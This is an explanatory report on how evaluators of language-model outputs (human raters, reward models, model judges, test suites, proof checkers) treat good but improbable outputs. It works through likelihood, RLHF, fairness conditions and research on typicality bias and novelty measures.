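# Judging Novel Model Outputs: Preference-Trained Reward Models Compared with Tests, Proofs and Measurements

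## How model outputs are generated and judged

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text can be an essay, a computer program, a formal proof, a molecule spelled out in letters or a research proposal. One request can yield thousands of different answers with little effort. A person, another model, a program or a laboratory instrument then has to sort the good ones from the rest. Anything that judges an output is an evaluator, and the model that produced it is the generator.

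These verdicts determine which of many candidate answers a user sees. Developers also use them in training so that the generator produces more of whatever scored well. An evaluator that underrates certain kinds of good answers can therefore keep users from seeing them and make the generator less likely to produce them.

### Probability, token by token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the model runs again on the longer text, and "the" gets 0.77. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.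 A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a prompt x and an output y of T tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Older systems shortened the history to keep prediction manageable. An n-gram model uses only the previous N−1 words to predict the next one (*N-gram Language Models*, lecture slides, 2026). Current models condition on everything before the token being predicted.

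Suppose the third token is "fish", with an assumed probability of 0.60, since the textbook's example stops after two tokens. The output "all the fish" then has probability 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.60 = 0.203. Replacing "fish" with an unexpected word, "herring", at 0.001, lowers the product to 0.00034, which makes the output 600 times less probable.

Multiplying hundreds of such numbers soon gives figures too small to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of "all the fish" is −0.82 − 0.26 − 0.51 = −1.59, and that of "all the herring" is −7.99; the closer to zero, the more probable. Longer outputs have lower totals almost automatically, since each further token multiplies in another number below one. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives −0.53 and −2.66. Perplexity is the same quantity turned back into an ordinary number:

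$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log P(y \mid x)\right)$$

The perplexity is therefore 1.7 for the fish and 14.3 for the herring. A perplexity of 14.3 corresponds to an even choice among about 14 tokens at every step. Comparing different models requires another precaution because they split text into tokens differently. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein, but another model might well split it into 20. Dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens avoids this problem.

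A low likelihood is limited evidence that an output is bad. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model is trained on billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and each correction raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned what text tends to follow other text, and the quality of the text affects its probabilities only indirectly. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which the prompt asked for the moon landing explained to a six-year-old, and the model continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The continuation is quite plausible, since lists of exercises look like this, but it is useless as an answer.

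Most low-likelihood outputs, however, are bad. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and "refrigerator" can be ruled out without an evaluator. In this report, "novel outputs" are the few that are good although the generator gave them a low likelihood, whether or not anyone has thought of them before.

### Training on preferences

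A base model only continues text, so developers train it further, first on many examples of instructions with suitable responses. In most cases they then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's choices between answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method is used mainly because recognising good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it or writing a rule for it.

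To train a reward model on preferences, the generator writes two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. The mark is only relative, so the winning answer can still be poor. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public preference dataset, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie. The winning answer falsely states that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. It won because the other answer was "Yes." In the formal description by Casper and colleagues, the examples come from the model itself. This matters for novel outputs because raters will almost never see an answer that the generator almost never writes.

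*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, reports how much comparison data two models used. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training recipe ChatGPT followed, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Tülu 3, a later model with a fully public training recipe, used about a million pairs.

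People are too slow to judge every output during training, so the next step is to fit a reward model, a network that predicts their choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number r, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

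Say answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, so raters should pick A about 82 times in 100. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B, in which case the adjustment pushes the two rewards closer together.

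That formula includes neither likelihood nor merit. If raters tend to choose answers that read as familiar, a well-fitted reward model gives those answers higher rewards, because familiarity predicts the raters' choices. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style and preferences that people find hard to quantify.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes variants in which the preferences can come from a language model instead of people. It also describes methods that define the reward through the generator's own probabilities, without a separate reward network.

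In the last step the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the generator towards what scored well. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a generator under enough pressure will drift into odd text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

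$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the generator in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions. In this case it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over outputs sampled from the generator. This difference measures how much more probable an output has become since training began, and it is zero if the probability hasn't changed.

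Suppose the herring is 600 times rarer than the fish in the reference model, and training is to make them equally common. The natural logarithm of 600 is 6.4, so with β at 0.1, the herring's reward has to exceed the fish's by 0.64. Under Bradley-Terry, this means that raters would have to prefer the herring about 65 times in 100. Even with a perfectly fair reward model, the objective favours outputs that were already probable, because its exact solution keeps the reference model's probability as a factor.

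### Other evaluators

A language model can also judge answers directly. Its prompt contains the question, two answers and instructions. In a well-known prompt that Lambert reprints, the model is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then choose a winner.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. Measurement requires someone to build or run the output, for example to find out how tightly a molecule binds or how long a piece of code takes to run.

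Tests, proof checkers and measurements are verifiers, which means their verdicts depend on what an output does or proves, not on how it reads. An evaluator is an oracle when the task itself determines the correct verdict, as the rules of chess determine who has won.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check that returns 1 if an output is correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the check compares the answer with a known one, and in coding it runs a test suite. Training then makes the outputs that earned a 1 more probable. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, writes the objective with the same KL penalty as above.

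*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which looks for learned substitutes where no exact check exists, describes rewards from exact checks as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model. That is fair for the comparison the check carries out, but a check can be very narrow. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt for an essay on aluminium cans that must contain three given keywords and run to more than 30 sentences. A program can verify both conditions perfectly without assessing whether the essay is worth reading.

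### Which evaluator would notice?

Suppose "all the herring" is the better line. In 3,000 outputs from the example model, the "fish" version would appear about 610 times. The "herring" version has a 64% chance of appearing at all, and if it does, it will probably appear once or twice. Which evaluator would pick it out?

A rater might take an unusual joke for a mistake, and a reward model will score it according to how raters judged similar lines, if they saw any. Unlike jokes, sorting programs can be checked with a test suite, which runs a strange program exactly as it runs an ordinary one. An evaluator must not mark an output down merely for being improbable, but a good evaluator should still mark down many improbable outputs, because they are worse on average.

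Some people who use language models for brainstorming believe that the bottleneck for new ideas is now judging which ones are good. A model can propose a thousand ways to slow climate change in an afternoon, but nearly all of them will be old, unworkable or trivial, and perhaps a handful will be good. If these users are right, better generation mostly adds to the number of proposals that someone has to sort through.

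Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming*, often cited in this connection, offers a different explanation for why language models, despite their knowledge, had apparently produced no major breakthrough at the time of writing. It suggests that models are held back by fixed weights, which stop them from learning from their own experience, and by the lack of any background thinking between requests. It proposes a loop in which a generator looks for a connection between two concepts drawn at random from memory, a critic scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the best results go back into memory. Gwern guesses that this might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, because nearly all pairs yield nothing useful.

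The loop works only if the critic judges well. Gwern is optimistic because judging is easier than making. For example, it is easier to laugh at a pun than to invent one. This is true of puns and probably of much else. But even if judging is easier on average, the critic could still fail on exactly the outputs the loop exists to find, and Gwern suggests in his essay that the most far-flung connections may be the important ones. He also briefly asks whether an outside authority should review finds before they enter memory, because the search could end up accepting finds that only seem good. This is perhaps the essay's most important question about novelty, and he leaves it open.

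Generation may also be a limit, because an evaluator can only choose among the candidates a model produces. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen et al., 2026) found that strong models produce a range of reasonable research ideas, but that this range is narrower than that of human researchers and shifted away from human taste.

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions whether a generator with a verifier attached is creative. He rejects the claim that language models are structurally unable to innovate, since people also build new ideas out of old ones, but he finds systems with verifiers too much like random search. He argues that a random number generator connected to a program that tests for primes will find new primes, yet nobody would credit the generator with inventing them. He is also unimpressed by a study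 in which model-written research ideas were rated more novel than human ones, because the model-written ideas seemed to him merely more random.

He has a point about credit, but the prime example supports the verifier on whether good outputs get found, because the numbers that pass are prime no matter who or what proposed them. Random search works for primes because they are common. Among numbers with about a hundred digits, roughly one in 230 is prime. Valid proofs of interesting theorems are so rare among random strings of letters that a checker would never get to accept one. A generator is useful because it raises that rate, which it does by putting most of its probability on outputs that resemble what people have already written.

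## What it means for a verdict to be independent of likelihood

A generator's good outputs tend to be more probable than its bad ones, so an accurate evaluator's verdicts will correlate with likelihood to some extent, even if the evaluator has no access to it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 familiar outputs (those the generator gave a high likelihood) are good, but only 20 of 1,000 improbable ones are. A perfect evaluator accepts 60% of the familiar outputs and 2% of the improbable ones, so its verdicts correlate strongly with likelihood.

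Plain statistical independence would require an evaluator to accept familiar and improbable outputs at the same rate, which would cause many errors whatever the rate. If the evaluator accepts 300 outputs from each group and picks them as well as possible, it still rejects 300 good familiar outputs and accepts 280 bad improbable ones. That makes 580 errors in 2,000 outputs, and no other shared rate gives fewer.

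Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made the same argument about loans. Under a rule called demographic parity, a lender must approve the same share of applicants from every group. If repayment rates differ between groups, the rule forbids a lender who knows exactly who will repay from approving exactly those applicants. Worse, it lets the lender pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages match. Hardt and his co-authors point out that this can easily happen when the lender has little data on one of the groups. Reward models similarly have little data on improbable outputs.

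The relationship between an output's probability and its quality depends on which outputs are compared. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured this relationship on six benchmarks with open models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they pooled answers to different questions, the more probable answers were usually more often correct. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was nearly perfect once they had sorted the answers into ten bins. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, base models' more probable answers were less often correct. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation averaged about zero. MATH500 was the exception, and the correlation tended to be higher on questions that the model mostly got right. Weighting votes among sampled answers by each answer's probability often did worse than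 a plain majority vote.

So likelihood is a fair guide to whether a model can handle a question, but it doesn't help much in picking among the model's answers. But Zenn and Geiping drew those 32 answers at a low temperature, so nearly all of them were likely ones. Their result doesn't cover very unlikely answers, almost all of which are junk. Over the whole range of likelihood, it is reasonable to assume a gap in the same direction as 600 against 20, though those numbers are invented.

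### Equal merit, equal verdict

A workable requirement compares only outputs of the same merit. Write V for the verdict, M for the output's true merit and L for its likelihood. For every level of merit m and every likelihood ℓ,

$$P(V = \text{accept} \mid M = m, L = \ell) = P(V = \text{accept} \mid M = m)$$

This is conditional independence, which statisticians write as V ⊥ L | M. In lending, L would be the applicant's group and M would be whether the applicant repays. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that once we know the true outcome, also learning the group should not change the prediction. For model outputs, this means that someone who knows how good an output is can't improve their guess about the verdict by also looking up the output's likelihood.

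Hardt and colleagues call the condition equalized odds. If outputs are simply good or bad, the evaluator must accept the same share of good outputs in both groups, and likewise the same share of bad ones. A perfect evaluator always meets this condition. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only that the shares match for good outputs. That is enough to protect novel outputs from extra false rejections. Matching shares for bad outputs matter to whoever has to deal with the bad outputs that are accepted.

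An evaluator that rejects everything or decides by coin toss meets the full condition but is useless, so accuracy is a separate requirement.

If the good familiar outputs are mostly excellent and the good improbable ones only just pass, any evaluator that makes occasional mistakes will accept the familiar ones more often. It will then look biased against improbable outputs even if it isn't. The comparison therefore needs outputs of nearly equal merit, not just outputs that both count as good.

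### A fair evaluator and a more accurate one

Two evaluators judge the 2,000 outputs. Evaluator A accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones in both groups, so it satisfies the condition. Evaluator B accepts 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones in the familiar group, but only 30% and 1% in the improbable group.

| Accepted outputs | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good familiar (of 600) | 540 | 570 |
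| Bad familiar (of 400) | 20 | 40 |
| Good improbable (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
| Bad improbable (of 980) | 49 | about 10 |
| Total errors | 131 | about 94 |
| Accuracy | about 93.5% | about 95.3% |

B is more accurate overall, but it accepts 6 of the 20 good improbable outputs, while A accepts 18. A accepts 56% of familiar outputs and 6.7% of improbable ones, so its verdicts still correlate with likelihood.

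There is a serious case for B, because improbable outputs include 49 bad ones for every good one, and an evaluator that ignores this throws away information. A accepts good outputs 18 times as readily as bad ones (0.90 divided by 0.05). For a familiar output, the odds of being good start at 600 to 400, and A's acceptance raises them to 27 to 1. For an improbable output, the odds start at 1 to 49, and A's acceptance raises them only to 18 to 49. About 27% of the improbable outputs A accepts are therefore good, compared with about 38% of those on B's shorter list. A mathematician who receives an unsolicited three-page proof of a famous conjecture reasons as B does and is almost always right. Hardt and colleagues give a lending example with the same feature, in which the statistically best predictor uses the applicant's group and so violates equalized odds.

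But with these numbers, the same argument also favors rejecting all 1,000 improbable outputs unread, because B would then make 90 errors instead of 94. Overall accuracy is a poor score for anyone looking for novel outputs, because the 20 that matter make up 1% of the total.

One remedy is to weight the errors. If missing a good improbable output counts as more than about four ordinary errors, A is better than B. Whether it should count for that much depends on what happens after the verdict. A later check can still catch a false acceptance, but a rejected output is usually not checked again. A has cut 1,000 improbable outputs to 67. A second evaluator with the same error rates would leave about 16 good outputs and two or three bad ones, provided that its mistakes were unrelated to A's, which is a strong assumption for judges of the same kind. No later check can recover the 14 good outputs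 that B rejected. However, if each check takes a laboratory three months, checking the 49 bad outputs that A accepted may take more time than anyone can spare, and B's list may then be the more sensible choice.

Even so, a prior against improbable outputs explains only part of what B misses. Suppose that both evaluators score each output and accept everything above a threshold, and that the scores of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width. Under these assumptions, A and B separate good from bad equally well on familiar outputs, and B just has a lower threshold. If B were as good at separating improbable outputs, it could raise its threshold until it accepted only 1% of the bad ones and would still accept about 73% of the good ones, or 14 to 15 of the 20, but it accepts only six. This shortfall occurs because B is worse at telling good from bad when the output is improbable,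 which base rates don't justify.

The two faults need different repairs. Hardt and colleagues show that if an evaluator separates good from bad equally well in both groups, setting a separate threshold for each group can restore equalized odds. If it separates them less well in one group, as B does, the only way to equalize the error rates without new information is to make its verdicts less accurate in the other group. They regard this as an incentive to collect better evidence about the group the evaluator handles badly. For improbable outputs, that would mean collecting more examples of known merit or adding a check based on something other than how the output reads.

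### How likelihood gets into a verdict

Likelihood and verdict are legitimately connected through merit, because good outputs tend to be more probable and evaluators tend to accept them. Holding merit fixed removes this connection, so any remaining dependence must have another source.

A verdict can depend on likelihood through human writing, which shapes both a generator's probabilities and what raters find familiar. If a model trained on a thousand sonnets gives a line low probability, someone who has read the same sonnets will probably find that line strange, even without seeing the model's probabilities. Marking the line down for being strange is typicality bias, which reward models learn from their raters.

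Likelihood can affect a verdict more directly when the generator and a language-model judge share a base model, because text that is improbable under one model is likely to be improbable under the other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judges that favored outputs from their own model family. Controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the two answers reduced the coefficient for family membership by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Much of the favoritism may therefore be due to likelihood, although the paper cautions that a judge's familiarity with an answer may also reflect the answer's real quality.

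A possible influence on a verdict may have little effect, however. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through their training. The models' own stories became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories when judging barely changed. Each judge read only the other family's stories, so the study provides little evidence about judges that share a base model with the generator.

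Filters are easier to overlook because they act before the evaluator does. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps the smallest set of next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, for example 0.95, and discards the rest. The "herring" from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.001, would probably be discarded. Suppose a filter lets through 90% of familiar outputs and 10% of improbable ones, whatever their merit. About two of the 20 good improbable outputs then reach evaluator A, which will probably accept both. A's verdicts are still independent of likelihood, so testing A alone would reveal nothing wrong, even though the system as a whole loses about 18 of the 20.

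Some filters can also distort the test of the evaluator. If a filter passes improbable outputs only when they are obviously good, the evaluator never judges improbable outputs whose merit is hard to see. The evaluator might judge those badly, but its record would show none of these errors.

Running a program doesn't by itself make the verdict depend on likelihood, because the generator's probabilities don't affect the result. But someone has to write the tests, and their expectations about what a solution looks like can make the verdict depend on likelihood after all.

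### Why the statistics cannot identify the cause

An evaluator that fails the condition, as B does, may be marking outputs down for being unfamiliar, but the numbers alone don't establish this. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary lenders. The first looks at an applicant's financial record and then adds or subtracts points for the applicant's group. The second looks only at wealth, which differs between the groups and, in this imaginary world, is all that determines the chance of repayment. Most people would object much more to the first lender than to the second. But Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that group, score and repayment have the same joint distribution in both cases, which means that no test using only these three quantities can tell the lenders apart.

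The same is true of model outputs. One evaluator might deduct points for odd phrasing, while another might check whether a research proposal has a workable control group, which improbable proposals more often lack. Either evaluator could produce B's table. Finding out which one did requires changing an output's likelihood without changing its merit, then checking whether the verdict changes.

It is hard to change the likelihood of a piece of prose without changing anything else about it. In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories from different stages of a model's training, so the stories in a pair could differ in more than predictability. In a follow-up, they tried to avoid this problem by making one model's stories less predictable. But their methods also broke some of the stories, and once they applied a minimum standard of quality, no clean comparison was left. This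 is much easier with programs, since renaming the variables changes a program's likelihood but not its behavior.

### What counts as novel

Gibberish is the simplest example of text that is improbable without being novel. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers rate short expressions from published fiction and from model-written stories. To count as creative, an expression had to make sense on its own, fit its context and seem original. The researchers also measured how unusual the wording was by looking up its word sequences in trillions of tokens of training text.

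Expressions with unusual wording were more likely to be rated creative, but about 91% of those in the most unusual quarter were not. Creative expressions were bound to be rare in any quarter, because the writers called only 7% of all expressions original. It matters at least as much that about a quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average. One of them, "Even when you're here, you're not here", uses some of the most common words in English.

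One of the unusual expressions that failed was a line by GPT-5, in which a character "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A reader could plausibly like that line. Merit in fiction is partly disputed, so conditional independence, which holds merit fixed, is only as well defined as merit is.

An improbable output may be memorized from a rare source and so not be new. For example, a model asked for a cough remedy might, once in ten thousand answers, give one that appears in a single old book of herbal medicine in its training data. If the remedy works, the answer meets the definition of a novel output because it is both good and improbable, even though the idea is centuries old. That is fine for some purposes, since a forgotten remedy that works is still useful.

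The usual per-token average can also make a very rare answer look extremely predictable if the answer is a long memorized passage. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting such a passage, and each of the next 200 tokens has a probability of 0.99. The negative log-likelihood then averages about 0.08 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). For comparison, stories by one of the base models in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment averaged about 1.9 nats per token when scored by a base model from the other family.

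The last case is a verifier's verdict of "correct", which doesn't show that a result is new to the world or important. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of Pythagoras's theorem every time anyone submits one. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on scientific discovery by language models, observes that correct results are not terribly hard to produce, for instance by stringing well-known facts together. Finding one that is both new and important is much harder, and researchers' views of what is important depend partly on taste and fashion. Someone has to search the literature to establish that a result is new, and a search that finds nothing can't completely rule out an earlier discovery.

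### Measures of novelty

The most direct measure is the average surprise per token, which is the negative log-likelihood from the example above. Its value depends on which model scores the text and on what comes before it. Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories without the prompts that had produced them. The opening tokens of any text have high surprise when the model has no information about its subject, and a short text has few other tokens to bring the average down. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini solved the problem by putting the prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

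Surprise doesn't include quality, so other researchers combine the two. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, start with the share of n-grams, or runs of n words, that never occur in the model's training data. They call this share originality, o, and combine it with a quality score q between 0 and 1 by taking the harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2\,o\,q}{o + q}$$

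The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. Gibberish with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, while a text with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. As the temperature of a 7-billion-parameter model increased, originality kept rising but quality eventually collapsed, so the combined score rose and then fell.

The choice of n makes a large difference. In stories from the instruction-trained version of the same model, 17% of four-word runs were unseen, compared with 42% of five-word runs and 68% of six-word runs. The method also requires access to the training data, which rules out most commercial models. Its more serious weakness is that the quality score comes from a language-model judge, whose scores correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task. If the judge and the human raters both undervalue unfamiliar text, the measure will undercount the outputs it is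 meant to find. Padmakumar and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which an inexperienced judge gives high marks to a poem without knowing that the model copied it.

In their early results, base models wrote less novel text than people did. A later version, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds a newer model family and limits this finding to some base models. Larger models and further training after pretraining raised novelty, mainly by improving quality. Clever prompting had a much smaller effect and often increased originality while lowering quality.

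Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, do without a separate judge and take both parts from a language model's probabilities. For a request x and an output y, their CoVO score is

$$s(x, y) = \lambda_v \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda_o \log p(y \mid x)$$

where the two λs are weights. The right-hand term rewards originality and grows as the output becomes less probable given the request. The left-hand term stands for value. It is high if the model, shown the output and asked to describe it, would be likely to come up with the request. In practice, the authors average both terms over tokens.

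This is an elegant way to measure whether an answer is on topic, but an answer can be on topic without being valuable. The model can infer a theorem about as easily from a wrong proof as from a correct one. The value term may also be too low for a good answer if the answer is so strange that the model can't connect it with the request. Because the score is a sum, a large gain in originality can make up for a loss of value. Franceschelli and Musolesi found that originality varied more than value, so they rescale the two parts or rank the outputs on each part separately and add the ranks.

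The formulas imply roughly the following scores in the difficult cases:

| Measure | Gibberish | Long recited passage | Old idea in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise per token | High | Low | Depends on the wording |
| Unseen n-grams and quality (Padmakumar and colleagues) | Low | Low | High if well written |
| CoVO (Franceschelli and Musolesi) | Depends on the weights | Low originality, possibly high value | High if the wording is improbable and on topic |

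None of the three can recognize an old idea in new words, because they all work on the surface of the text. The two combined scores also violate conditional independence by design, since they rate the less familiar of two equally good outputs higher. That may be useful for pushing a generator away from its habits, but it makes the scores biased as verdicts on merit, in the opposite direction from evaluator B. Someone who wants outputs that are both good and improbable is better off with two separate numbers, the likelihood and a verdict on merit that doesn't depend on it.

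## Human raters and unfamiliar work

Psychologists had measured people's liking for familiar things long before anyone paid people to compare model outputs. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Zajonc showed students invented words and told them the words were Turkish adjectives. Some words appeared once or twice, others as many as 25 times. The students then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad, and the more often they had seen a word, the more positive they guessed its meaning was. The words shown most often varied between students, so the sound of the words can't explain the result. Zajonc found similar results with Chinese-like characters and yearbook photographs of strangers.

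Because the words meant nothing, none deserved a better judgment than another. This makes the experiment an unusually clear case of people judging items of equal merit differently.

Later psychologists attribute part of the effect to processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, displayed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read. Readers judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman argue in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004) that ease feels pleasant in itself and that people credit the pleasure to whatever they are looking at. Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) concluded in their review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, that ease has similar effects whether it comes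 from a clean typeface, a rhyme or a pronounceable name. People often correct for this ease, though, once they notice its source is irrelevant.

Text that a language model predicts well is probably also easier for people to read. But a rater who spends several minutes on an answer has much more information to judge by than a student looking at an invented word, so the effect of reading ease on ratings could easily disappear.

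### An estimate from helpfulness ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tried to measure how much of it remains. They assume that the reward implied by people's ratings has two main parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here r_true is the response's true usefulness, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a base model, used as a measure of how typical the text is. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The weight α is the typicality bias. If α is zero, ratings depend on likelihood only through usefulness, the condition the previous section set for an evaluator.

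The data came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and his co-authors took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They then tested whether the difference in likelihood predicted which response got the higher helpfulness score:

$$P(A \text{ rated more helpful}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha\,\Delta)}$$

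where Δ is A's average log-likelihood per token minus B's. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for either figure.

The "fish" and "herring" lines from the first section differ by 2.13 nats per token. If they were equally good, these estimates imply that raters would choose the "fish" line 77 to 80 times in 100. Most real pairs are much closer in likelihood. The published odds ratios imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats among the matched pairs. Under the Llama estimate, a response that is one standard deviation less typical than the other response is chosen about 41% of the time. This bias is modest for a single verdict but would matter over a million comparisons.

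When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for the difference in correctness, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

The first equation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, but the estimates of α use the average per token. For a response of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. The estimates therefore can't be used directly in formulas for how the bias sharpens a model during training, because those formulas use the total.

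### What else α could be measuring

The matched pairs have equal correctness scores, but that doesn't make them equally good. Two answers can both score 3 out of 4 although one is clearer, better organized or free of a small slip that the other contains. If base models also find clear writing more predictable, the regression will attribute some of the value of clarity to typicality. Roughly,

$$\hat{\alpha} \approx \alpha + \lambda\,\delta$$

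where λ is how much a point of clarity adds to the reward and δ is how much clarity rises with each nat per token. Suppose raters have no typicality bias at all, λ is 1 and δ is 0.57. The regression still returns 0.57.

HelpSteer contains scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the paper's reported regressions control only for correctness. The lack of a control for length is a particular concern because longer responses tend to look more predictable per token, and raters often favor them for reasons unrelated to typicality. Nik Khah and Bahreini held length fixed when they measured how much model judges favor predictable stories, and the same control would be easy to add here.

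The same raters also scored both correctness and helpfulness, so a rater who likes a familiar answer may give it higher marks for both. Matching on correctness would then pair a familiar answer with an unfamiliar one that is actually more correct, and the estimate of α would be too low. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, but too high seems more likely, because of clarity and length.

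*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, a 2026 study, shows how much clarity could matter. People compared scientific texts with versions revised by a language model. They tended to prefer the revisions, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. They disagreed strongly about which version seemed more trustworthy or authentic. The revised texts are presumably also more predictable to a base model. If so, a preference for them would raise α even when raters were responding to clearer writing.

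Text that is familiar to a model can also be unfamiliar to a person. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 annotators compare model-written answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the model's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced their responses. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that people simply like whatever resembles the writing they are used to. The annotators may have liked the model's answers for being fuller or tidier.

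### More datasets, and a curve

An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* extends the analysis to four more preference datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. It counts how often the preferred response is also the more likely one under the base model. The rates range from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries compared by people, they range from 51.6% to 56.4%, and the lowest rate can't be distinguished from chance with only 2,500 pairs.

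These pairs are not matched on correctness, and good outputs tend to be more probable than bad ones, so even a perfect rater would prefer the more likely response more than half the time. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, was labeled by GPT-4 instead of people, yet its rates are as high as those of most of the others. An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling*, submitted to ICLR, describes the same figures as the rate at which base models agree with the preference labels before any preference training, which is at least as natural a reading. A model trained on a great deal of good writing will agree with human raters to some extent simply because both favor good writing.

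Describing the effect of likelihood with a single number α also assumes that the effect is linear. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations by GPT-2, an early language model, chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. The least likely text was nonsense, and the most likely text repeated itself or the prompt. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives a general account of this pattern, in which highly rated text is about as surprising as the model's own samples are on average. Models rarely write text likely enough to fall in the range where ratings decline (less than 0.5% of samples in the GPT-2 experiment), but the decline shows that people don't simply want the most predictable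 text.

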